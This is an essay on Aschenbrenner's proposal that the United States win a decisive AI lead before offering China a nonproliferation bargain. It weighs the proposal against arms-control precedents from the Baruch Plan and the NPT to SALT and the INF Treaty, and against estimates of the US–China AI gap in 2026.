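# Aschenbrenner's plan to deal with China from a decisive AI lead, and the record of arms control

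## What Aschenbrenner proposes and what his critics answer

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on June 4, 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He expects AI to match skilled people at most mental work by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to follow by 2030. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that this timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also proposes that the United States get far ahead of China first and negotiate afterwards. Whether that is the right order is partly a historical question, because states have tried to limit dangerous weapons both from positions of strength and as rough equals.

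### From superintelligence to an offer

Aschenbrenner sets out the policy in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "The Free World Must Prevail". He begins with military technology, arguing that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of automated researchers and get through decades of weapons development in a few years. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country as large a military advantage.

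Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China does, but Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be decisive even against a nuclear power. He sketches possible weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers that a state relies on to survive a first attack. Swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow such work, but he still concludes that the leader could wipe out a rival's military power without heavy casualties. If AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one, a process he calls the intelligence explosion, a lead of only months might be enough.

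Aschenbrenner thinks China could still compete. In 2024 Chinese firms could already make chips good enough for training large models, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Chinese spies could also steal American laboratories' methods or trained models unless the laboratories became far more secure.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of agreeing on a safety treaty before anyone has won the race "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each side would then be tempted to leave the agreement, or break it in secret, before the other could respond, a move usually called breakout. In a close race, he writes, any arms control arrangement "seems extremely unstable", at least in the early period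 around superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion without pausing to check that it could still control its own systems. With about two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by stopping for six months at a critical moment.

Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China last, once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. He reasons that China and other adversaries will then see that they cannot win and will negotiate, and that the United States would rather avoid a standoff or a desperate attack on its AI projects. The offer may come some time before the United States has the weapons that would make China's nuclear forces useless.

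### The terms and their precedents

"The Free World Must Prevail" summarizes a bargain in which the United States guarantees noninterference and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner gives the details in the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, which is mainly about his prediction that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence. The United States would offer a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, a share of the benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they deploy, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses.

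Aschenbrenner proposes a deliberately lopsided bargain in which the United States keeps superintelligence and China renounces it. He does not explain in either chapter how China could check the American promise of noninterference, or what China could do if a later president broke it.

Aschenbrenner takes his models from the nuclear age. He bases the alliance of democracies that would build superintelligence together on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The partners in the new alliance would be Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. The Quebec Agreement bound two wartime allies, so it is no evidence about dealing with a rival. He models the wider offer on Atoms for Peace, the American program of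 the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced the bomb.

The United States led, offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, and backed the resulting rules with its military power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". He does not deny that rivals have sometimes limited their weapons on other terms, although the phrase taken alone sounds as if he does.

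In a footnote, Aschenbrenner grants that the arms control of the 1980s reduced nuclear weapons substantially and was stable. He attributes that stability to assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so a crash program to build more would have gained a cheater little. He argues that arms control is unstable when arsenals are very small or technology is changing fast, because a cheater can then overtake everyone else. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as one such failure and expects AI to resemble it. He and his critics both accept that Cold War rivals made agreements, but they disagree about whether AI will leave rivals the margin of safety that made those agreements tolerable.

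### Two claims, and what "strength" means

Aschenbrenner's plan rests on two claims. The first is that rivals can make no stable deal until one of them has a decisive lead. The second is that China will accept a deal offered from such a lead, and that the deal will last. Evidence about one claim has little bearing on the other. Someone could think that agreements between equals are feasible and still expect a dominant America to get better terms, or see no hope for a treaty during the race and also expect an offer from dominance to provoke a war. The agreements that Washington and Moscow reached as rough equals are relevant to the first claim, and the offers America made during its atomic monopoly are relevant to the second. Even if such an offer is accepted, a state that signs because it has no choice may cheat once the lead shrinks.

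Testing either claim requires knowing what kind of strength a country had, because people use "strength" for quite different situations. A decisive lead, or dominance, is an advantage large enough to defeat a rival, even one with nuclear weapons, while suffering little harm. Superiority is having more or better weapons than a rival that could still retaliate with terrible effect. Parity is rough equality, in which neither side gains much by striking first. A country facing a superior rival can still refuse a demand because it can inflict unbearable damage if the rival uses force, but a country facing a decisive lead lacks that protection.

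Writers on AI blur the distinction between military superiority and a decisive advantage. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats that as the same goal as Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage, but superiority in the Cold War sense would be a much smaller goal.

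Mateusz mainly argues that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent is not enough to subdue it. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger and failed. Iraq therefore serves as an example for both men. In 1991 the coalition defeated the Iraqi army in four days. In the later war the United States set out to change the country's government for good, and Mateusz counts the result as an abject failure. Aschenbrenner's evidence is about destroying armies, but his offer requires getting a country to live by the terms for decades.

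It is also hard to settle the matter from history, because probably no state has ever held a decisive lead over a rival with nuclear weapons. The closest precedents are offers made from superiority or from a short-lived monopoly, and Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that the advantage he has in mind would be greater. He also writes that the chance of a good enough agreement seems slim, not that one is impossible, so a single successful treaty would count against his view without refuting it.

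### The objection

Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence weakens his case that China will wait for an American offer. If he is right and China's leaders come to agree with him, they will know that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them. They will have strong reason to act while they still can, by theft, sabotage or war. The promise of noninterference will do little to hold them back, because once the United States has that power, only its goodwill would enforce the promise.

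The nuclear record also seems to suggest that rivals agree to arms control when neither has a decisive lead. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals when neither could dominate the other. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed while only the United States had the bomb. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union would not acquire one. If these cases are a fair guide, Aschenbrenner's plan to wait for a decisive lead would have the United States seek an agreement under conditions in which rivals have failed to reach one.

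*Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), a newsletter essay by a colleague of the physicist Anthony Aguirre, predicts that China and Russia would probably take preemptive military action to stop the United States from becoming a permanent hegemon. It also cites signs that Beijing might cooperate instead, such as President Xi raising AI risk at a July 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a report that Mateusz summarizes, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply a danger of war between great powers. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects both sides to lose massively if either one finishes.

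Mateusz asks what happens if the United States wins the race but its lead is not decisive. It would have little time before China caught up, and few attractive ways to use that time. He notes that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and doubts that it would attack China just before China caught up.

This last argument is good, but it also weakens the prediction of preemptive war in *Panda vs. Eagle*. If the United States held back while hostile states built up nuclear forces, China might hold back too, and the essay cites no past case of such a war. China would, however, face something worse than a rival catching up. Aschenbrenner also foresees the danger of a last-ditch attack, and his offer is partly meant to prevent one, but he gives no reason for China to believe the offer.

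### The American lead in late 2026

Aschenbrenner puts a healthy lead at about two years. In the autumn of 2026, the United States had perhaps a quarter to a third of that. In the New York Times report *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (September 23), Volz and Metz (2026) wrote that Western experts generally put the country around six months ahead of China in leading models. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Both estimates are close to the average gap of seven months that the research group Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025, when the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

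The American lead looked smaller for a few weeks in the summer. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested that the lead might have collapsed. Kimi had placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. But the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, found its hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That result matters more to Aschenbrenner's plan than the ranking does, because he lists hacking among the first military uses of superintelligence. By November 27 people were talking about a widening gap, which Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put at up to nine months.

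In a joint report of November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's AI progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the size of the American lead depends partly on how well American companies guard their systems, as Aschenbrenner warned in 2024.

It is unclear whether a lead of six to nine months is long enough for Aschenbrenner's plan. He thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, so the United States might win with its current lead. He also thinks that two months would leave no margin for safety and that two years would leave enough, but he does not say how much margin eight months would leave. His offer also depends on China's leaders recognizing that they have lost. The American press reported in July 2026 that the lead had vanished and in November that it was growing, and neither report gave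 them much reason to concede.

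## Offers made from a lead: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's offer is the Baruch Plan of June 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy with every country, including the Soviet Union, if they all put the dangerous parts of the technology under international control.

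### The plan of 1946

The idea came from a committee that James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the committee asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a policy, and finished its report in March. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the technology and promote peaceful research, but did not propose outlawing nuclear weapons. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to represent the United States at the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

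Baruch presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 countries, on June 14. In his speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces in full as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. Only the Authority could run plants capable of making bomb material or do research on atomic explosives. This would also make inspection easier, because an inspector who found anyone else running such a plant would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was for. Countries could still have research reactors, radioactive tracers and some atomic power under license, and the Authority would lease them "denatured" material, which is harder to turn into a bomb.

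The order of steps caused much of the trouble. Baruch said countries first had to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set the punishments for violators. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its full know-how. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit foreign surveyors and inspectors while America still had its bombs. Baruch gave no dates and left the stages for negotiators to write into the Authority's charter. He also made the American contribution subject to the country's "constitutional processes", so Congress could have stopped it.

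Baruch also proposed to end the right of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council to veto punishments in atomic cases. Moscow would have lost its legal protection against a vote by countries that mostly sided with Washington.

American officials had their own reasons for wanting control before disarmament. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history.

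### Moscow's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them, finished or unfinished, within three months. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, presents this as the natural response to a plan that would have given the United States total control of nuclear production and research. But the deadline would have bound only the United States, since no other country had any bombs to destroy.

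The Soviet position later moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on papers from Stalin's archive. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow would presumably have kept its veto. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal helped deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly in the meantime.

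When the commission voted on December 31, ten countries supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption, although diplomats kept debating it into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the offer failed

Gideon Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, thinks a key reason the Baruch Plan failed was that the United States already had the bomb. In his view, the Soviet Union would not agree to stop building one until the United States had restored the balance of power by giving up its own. He is hopeful about AI because nobody has superintelligence yet and neither the American nor the Chinese government can be sure of winning a race to it, so both might prefer to forgo it. He also points out that the Baruch Plan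 took only about a year to draw up and negotiate.

The events of 1946 partly support Futerman's explanation, since the two governments did disagree over who should disarm first. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, and the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. But Stalin's bomb program was already ten months old when Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. If Gromyko was right, an American promise to disarm first might have embarrassed the Soviet government without stopping its program.

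Futerman's hope for an agreement before anyone has the weapon is harder to test, because nobody tried it with the atomic bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August about an arms race, but neither leader opened talks with Stalin.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. The Baruch Plan shows that being ahead was not enough to get this offer accepted, but it cannot prove that a rival will refuse every offer from a leader.

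Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 but was far from having a decisive lead, with only about nine bombs. American officials valued the bombs as a counterweight to the Soviet army, which suggests that they hoped to deter the Soviet Union and didn't think they could disarm it without heavy losses. Stalin could refuse the Baruch Plan and live with the consequences, but China might not be able to refuse a similar offer if the United States could destroy its nuclear forces.

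This is a good reply, but it fits badly with other parts of his argument. Situational Awareness likens the arrival of superintelligence to the start of the atomic era, when, on Aschenbrenner's account, those with the new weapon had "complete dominance" over those without it. The United States had no such dominance over the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb. Aschenbrenner would also make his offer once an American victory is clear, which may be before the United States has the weapons to enforce it. China's leaders would then be roughly where Stalin was in 1946, aware that they were behind but still able to refuse. Aschenbrenner expects them to negotiate because they will know they cannot win, but Stalin responded to Hiroshima by ordering a crash program the same month.

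Stalin also turned down better terms than Aschenbrenner's plan would offer China. Baruch promised that the United States would eventually dispose of its bombs and hand control to an international body, whereas Aschenbrenner would have the United States keep superintelligence.

### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States builds human-level AI a year or two before China, which then starts a national effort to catch up. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek UN approval for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Branwen asks supporters of a race which option they would choose and why a government would actually carry it out.

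Gwern's example is the Manhattan Project. He argues that once its leaders could see that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects, they should have asked what an American atomic bomb would achieve, since it was bound to make the Soviet Union want one too. During its monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, the United States enlarged its arsenal and made an offer, the Baruch Plan, that failed. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once. Gwern grants that this could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but says it was never going to happen.

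Aschenbrenner names the offer as the next step but does not say what the United States should do if China declines. In 1946 Washington had no response it was willing to carry out if Moscow refused, and Moscow caught up. Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead in superintelligence would widen too quickly for a rival to close. But according to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from AI laboratories with wartime security, leaving rival teams close behind.

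### Atoms for Peace and the treaty of 1968

Aschenbrenner draws his own evidence from later events. President Eisenhower began the Atoms for Peace program with a speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953, proposing that countries pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for four years, and it also became a donor. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarizes research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller on how both superpowers abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and shared nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards, the two superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency.

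The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this sharing into a bargain. *The Nuclear Club*, a history, explains that the treaty closed the group of recognized nuclear powers on January 1, 1967, limiting it to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other countries that joined the treaty renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear programs. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

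Washington and Moscow wrote this bargain together. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, notes that they submitted identical drafts to the UN disarmament committee ten months before negotiators agreed the final text in June 1968. The Soviet Union was closing the gap in nuclear forces at the time, and the treaty let it keep every weapon it had.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the regime could not have worked without both superpowers. Some countries would want the bomb whatever everyone else did, and somebody had to coerce them. If only one superpower did so, the other could exploit its restraint. Even two superpowers could police only a few countries, so most had to find the bargain worthwhile and comply willingly. They support this with the history of the negotiations and data on how each superpower reacted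 when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made it to other countries' disadvantage.

Historians disagree about why the superpowers came round to this in the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman emphasize the trouble each had with a newly nuclear ally, Washington with France and Moscow with China. Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks the approach of parity mattered more. While the United States was safe from Soviet attack, it could station missiles in Europe and give allies some control over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach America, that became too dangerous. Moscow cared above all about keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti's explanation is worse for Aschenbrenner, because in it America's loss of safety helped bring about the agreement. But on either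 account the Soviet Union signed because it wanted other countries to stay non-nuclear, and American strength does little to explain that.

American power did help with weaker countries. West Germany and South Korea found it easier to do without the bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. In 1995, with the Soviet Union gone, American diplomats also won an indefinite extension of the treaty, which *A Subtle Call to Greatness* says the two superpowers could not have achieved together during the Cold War. This is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that an unrivaled country can make a regime last. The American delegation won by outmaneuvering most of the world's states, but Russia and China had little reason to resist, since the treaty let them keep their weapons.

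Aschenbrenner's plan puts China in a position much closer to West Germany's in 1968 than to the Soviet Union's. China would have to renounce the technology while its main rival kept it, without an American alliance to make up for the loss. It never accepted such terms for nuclear weapons. It tested a bomb in 1964, stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and then joined as a recognized nuclear power.

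### What sharing spreads

Dodge and Hochberg object to the sharing itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they call Atoms for Peace a discouraging precedent because technology and trained people from the program occasionally ended up in weapons programs, citing India, Pakistan and Iran. Pakistan's atomic energy commission received training and a Canadian-designed reactor. Iran signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957 and had a research reactor in Tehran ten years later. They conclude that an international sharing scheme can help a determined country build a weapon sooner. For AI, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

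Baruch saw a version of this problem in 1946. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but that once the Authority had built peaceful plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. He also warned that the public overestimated denaturing as a safeguard.

The force of this objection depends on what Aschenbrenner means by sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. If the United States gave China medicines or cheap energy developed with American AI systems, China would learn little about building such systems. If it gave China the models, or trained Chinese engineers to build them, it would repeat the risk of Atoms for Peace with a technology whose civilian and military uses are harder to separate. Sharing only the medicines and energy would be safer but less attractive to China, which would depend on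 the United States to keep supplying them.

Dodge and Hochberg say only that the leakage was occasional, which does not show that sharing did more harm than good. The countries involved might also have reached the same point more slowly by other routes. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and on their theory it could do so only because most countries found the bargain worth keeping. A scheme of pure denial would have required policing many more unwilling countries. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe that tries to combine sharing and denial. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI and share its benefits widely, but withhold essential inputs, such as chips, from countries that stayed out.

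### Whether such offers last

The treaty has lasted more than half a century, though some countries stayed out of it and North Korea left to build a bomb. Its members still argue over whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain, which the research group BASIC described in 2026 as under increasing strain. BASIC recalled that the other countries had given up the bomb in return for a binding promise of disarmament talks. Aschenbrenner's terms contain no such promise and set no date or condition for the United States to give up its own advantage, so China would have less reason to keep the deal if it ever found a way out.

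The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI systems away from everyone else than for Aschenbrenner's plan. Washington and Moscow persuaded other countries to renounce a weapon that both of them kept, and each had its own reasons to help enforce the rule. The United States could seek a similar agreement on AI before it had a decisive lead, but it would have to accept China as a partner with advanced AI of its own, which Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to prevent.

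## Agreements made without dominance: SALT, the INF Treaty and the AI talks of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained other countries but did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles and had no end date.

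### The bargain of 1972

SALT I held each country to roughly the land-based launchers it already had or was building, about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. By retiring older missiles, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union many more launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a different target, while the Soviet Union did not test such a missile until 1973. At the time of signing, the United States had about twice as many long-range warheads. It also had far more bombers, which the agreement left out. The two countries had parity in the loose sense that each led in something and neither could attack the other and escape destruction.

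The ABM Treaty protected that last condition. A missile defense could make a surprise attack more attractive, though the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily told the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, in 1967 that defense was moral and aggression immoral. No system of the time could have stopped a thousand missiles arriving together. But a country that struck first and destroyed most of its rival's missiles would face only a weak retaliation, and even a modest defense might stop much of that. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to build more missiles to be sure that some got through. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and both governments deliberately left most of their people undefended. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would produce the kind of large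 missile defense that the treaty banned.

Neither side sent inspectors. Each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, large radars and submarines under construction, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, explain that avoiding inspections mattered to Moscow because it feared what foreign inspectors might learn about its bases and that openness might weaken its authority at home. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, which was one reason the two sides counted launchers instead.

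ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a newsletter article from May 2024, shortly before Aschenbrenner's essay, argues that real negotiation came only once the Soviet Union was close to parity with the United States. The dates mostly fit. In the mid-1960s the United States had several times as many long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union rebuffed President Johnson's first proposal to limit missile defenses. Talks opened in November 1969, at about the time the Soviet Union caught up in land-based missiles. The two governments had set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, but neither agreement required anyone to give up missiles.

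In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. Stability means removing the incentive to strike first, while advantage means holding a rival back more than oneself. American officials wanted both in 1972. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote to Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

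Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an American advantage in missile defense. They believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defense than anything the Soviets could build, and they proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 main sites. Congress nearly rejected it in August 1969, when the vice president had to break a tied Senate vote to save funding for the first phase. Laird and Packard then supported a strict limit on missile defenses, since it would hold the Soviets to the few sites that Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they had the negotiators ask for four American sites to the Soviets' one. The negotiators spent most of a year on this and fell back to asking for two to one. Nixon and Kissinger finally concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

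The advocates of advantage got more of what they wanted in the rest of the text. The treaty allowed some testing and research on more advanced defenses, and Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep that freedom. American officials also insisted on a clause letting either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In December 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw under that clause. Maurer thinks the treaty had by then served the American officials' purpose, because it had held back Soviet and Russian defenses while the United States improved its own technology.

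This history offers Aschenbrenner some support, since American leaders did want to protect a technological lead while they negotiated. But in 1972 the lead in missile defense was mostly a forecast, and the Americans tried and failed to use it to get better terms. The Soviet Union signed because the limits were equal and because it did not foresee, or did not mind, how the United States might use the withdrawal clause 30 years later.

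Multiple warheads turned out worse for the United States. Leaving them out of SALT I preserved the American lead but also left the Soviet Union free to catch up. From the mid-1970s the Soviets put multiple warheads on missiles much larger than the American ones, and American planners began to worry that their silos were vulnerable. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about what such weapons would lead to.

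### The missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence for "peace through strength". In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. In December 1979 it decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. The Soviet Union refused to give up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, after enormous protests in Western Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the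 talks.

Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the zero option. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The two countries also accepted checks that neither would have accepted in 1972. They exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors visited the bases to confirm the numbers, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and could return at short notice for 13 years. American inspectors lived outside a factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitored its gates around the clock. The factory made a permitted long-range missile that was hard to tell from an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

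The peace-through-strength reading is that the NATO deployment made all of this possible. The new Pershing II missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Moscow could get rid of them only by giving up missiles of its own. ChinaTalk, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, notes that Reagan expanded American forces and reopened the competition in missile defense while making aggressive arms control proposals. This reading explains the terms well, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted roughly what it had rejected in 1981, when NATO had nothing in Europe to trade.

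It explains the timing less well. The American missiles began arriving in 1983, but neither Yuri Andropov nor Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union for the next 16 months, took the deal. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 wanting to spend less on the military and improve relations with the West. At first he insisted that any agreement include limits on missile defense, but in February 1987 he dropped that condition for the INF missiles. According to Egel and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also decided in the mid-1980s that they needed less secrecy than before, which helped them accept inspectors.

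Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote that article and the study of nuclear collusion discussed earlier, develops a general theory of this kind of change in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She argues that political upheaval inside a country makes arms control more likely because its rivals become less sure what to expect. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will cheat does not sign anything. If a new leader or unrest at home lowers that confidence to nearer 50 percent, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with strong inspections in case the rival does cheat. She calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", two states that had relied on informal restraint start to doubt each other and write down an agreement with light monitoring.

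Vaynman's opening example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met in Miami to settle the remaining issues. Verification topped their list, and they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In late 1986, Soviet advisers had written memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders also wondered whether a weakened Reagan had become serious about restraint, though she concedes that precise accounts are scarce.

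Vaynman's theory explains why the inspections were so strict, which American strength alone does not. It is weaker on why the agreement came in 1987 and not earlier. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, yet the talks collapsed despite this upheaval in the leadership. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average. The most plausible explanation is probably that NATO's missile deployment gave Moscow a reason to want a trade, but it took a new leader, Gorbachev, to make one.

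Even on the reading most favorable to Reagan, the United States did not have a decisive lead. The Soviet Union had more than 35,000 nuclear warheads in 1987 by most estimates and could have destroyed the United States many times over. Gorbachev could have refused the treaty, as his predecessors had, and lived with the Pershings. NATO had leverage because Moscow wanted its missiles removed, and Reagan got his agreement by removing them. A policy modeled on the INF Treaty would have the United States compete hard with China while negotiating, and be prepared to give up some of what it had built, whereas Aschenbrenner would have it win first and give up no capability afterwards.

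Some arms control agreements have been more one-sided. Egel and Vaynman dispute the common view that arms control requires parity, citing the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, and the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program. These show that a weaker country will sometimes sign an unequal agreement. But Germany had lost the war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons and wanted relief from sanctions. Neither agreement lasted, and Germany began evading its limits almost at once.

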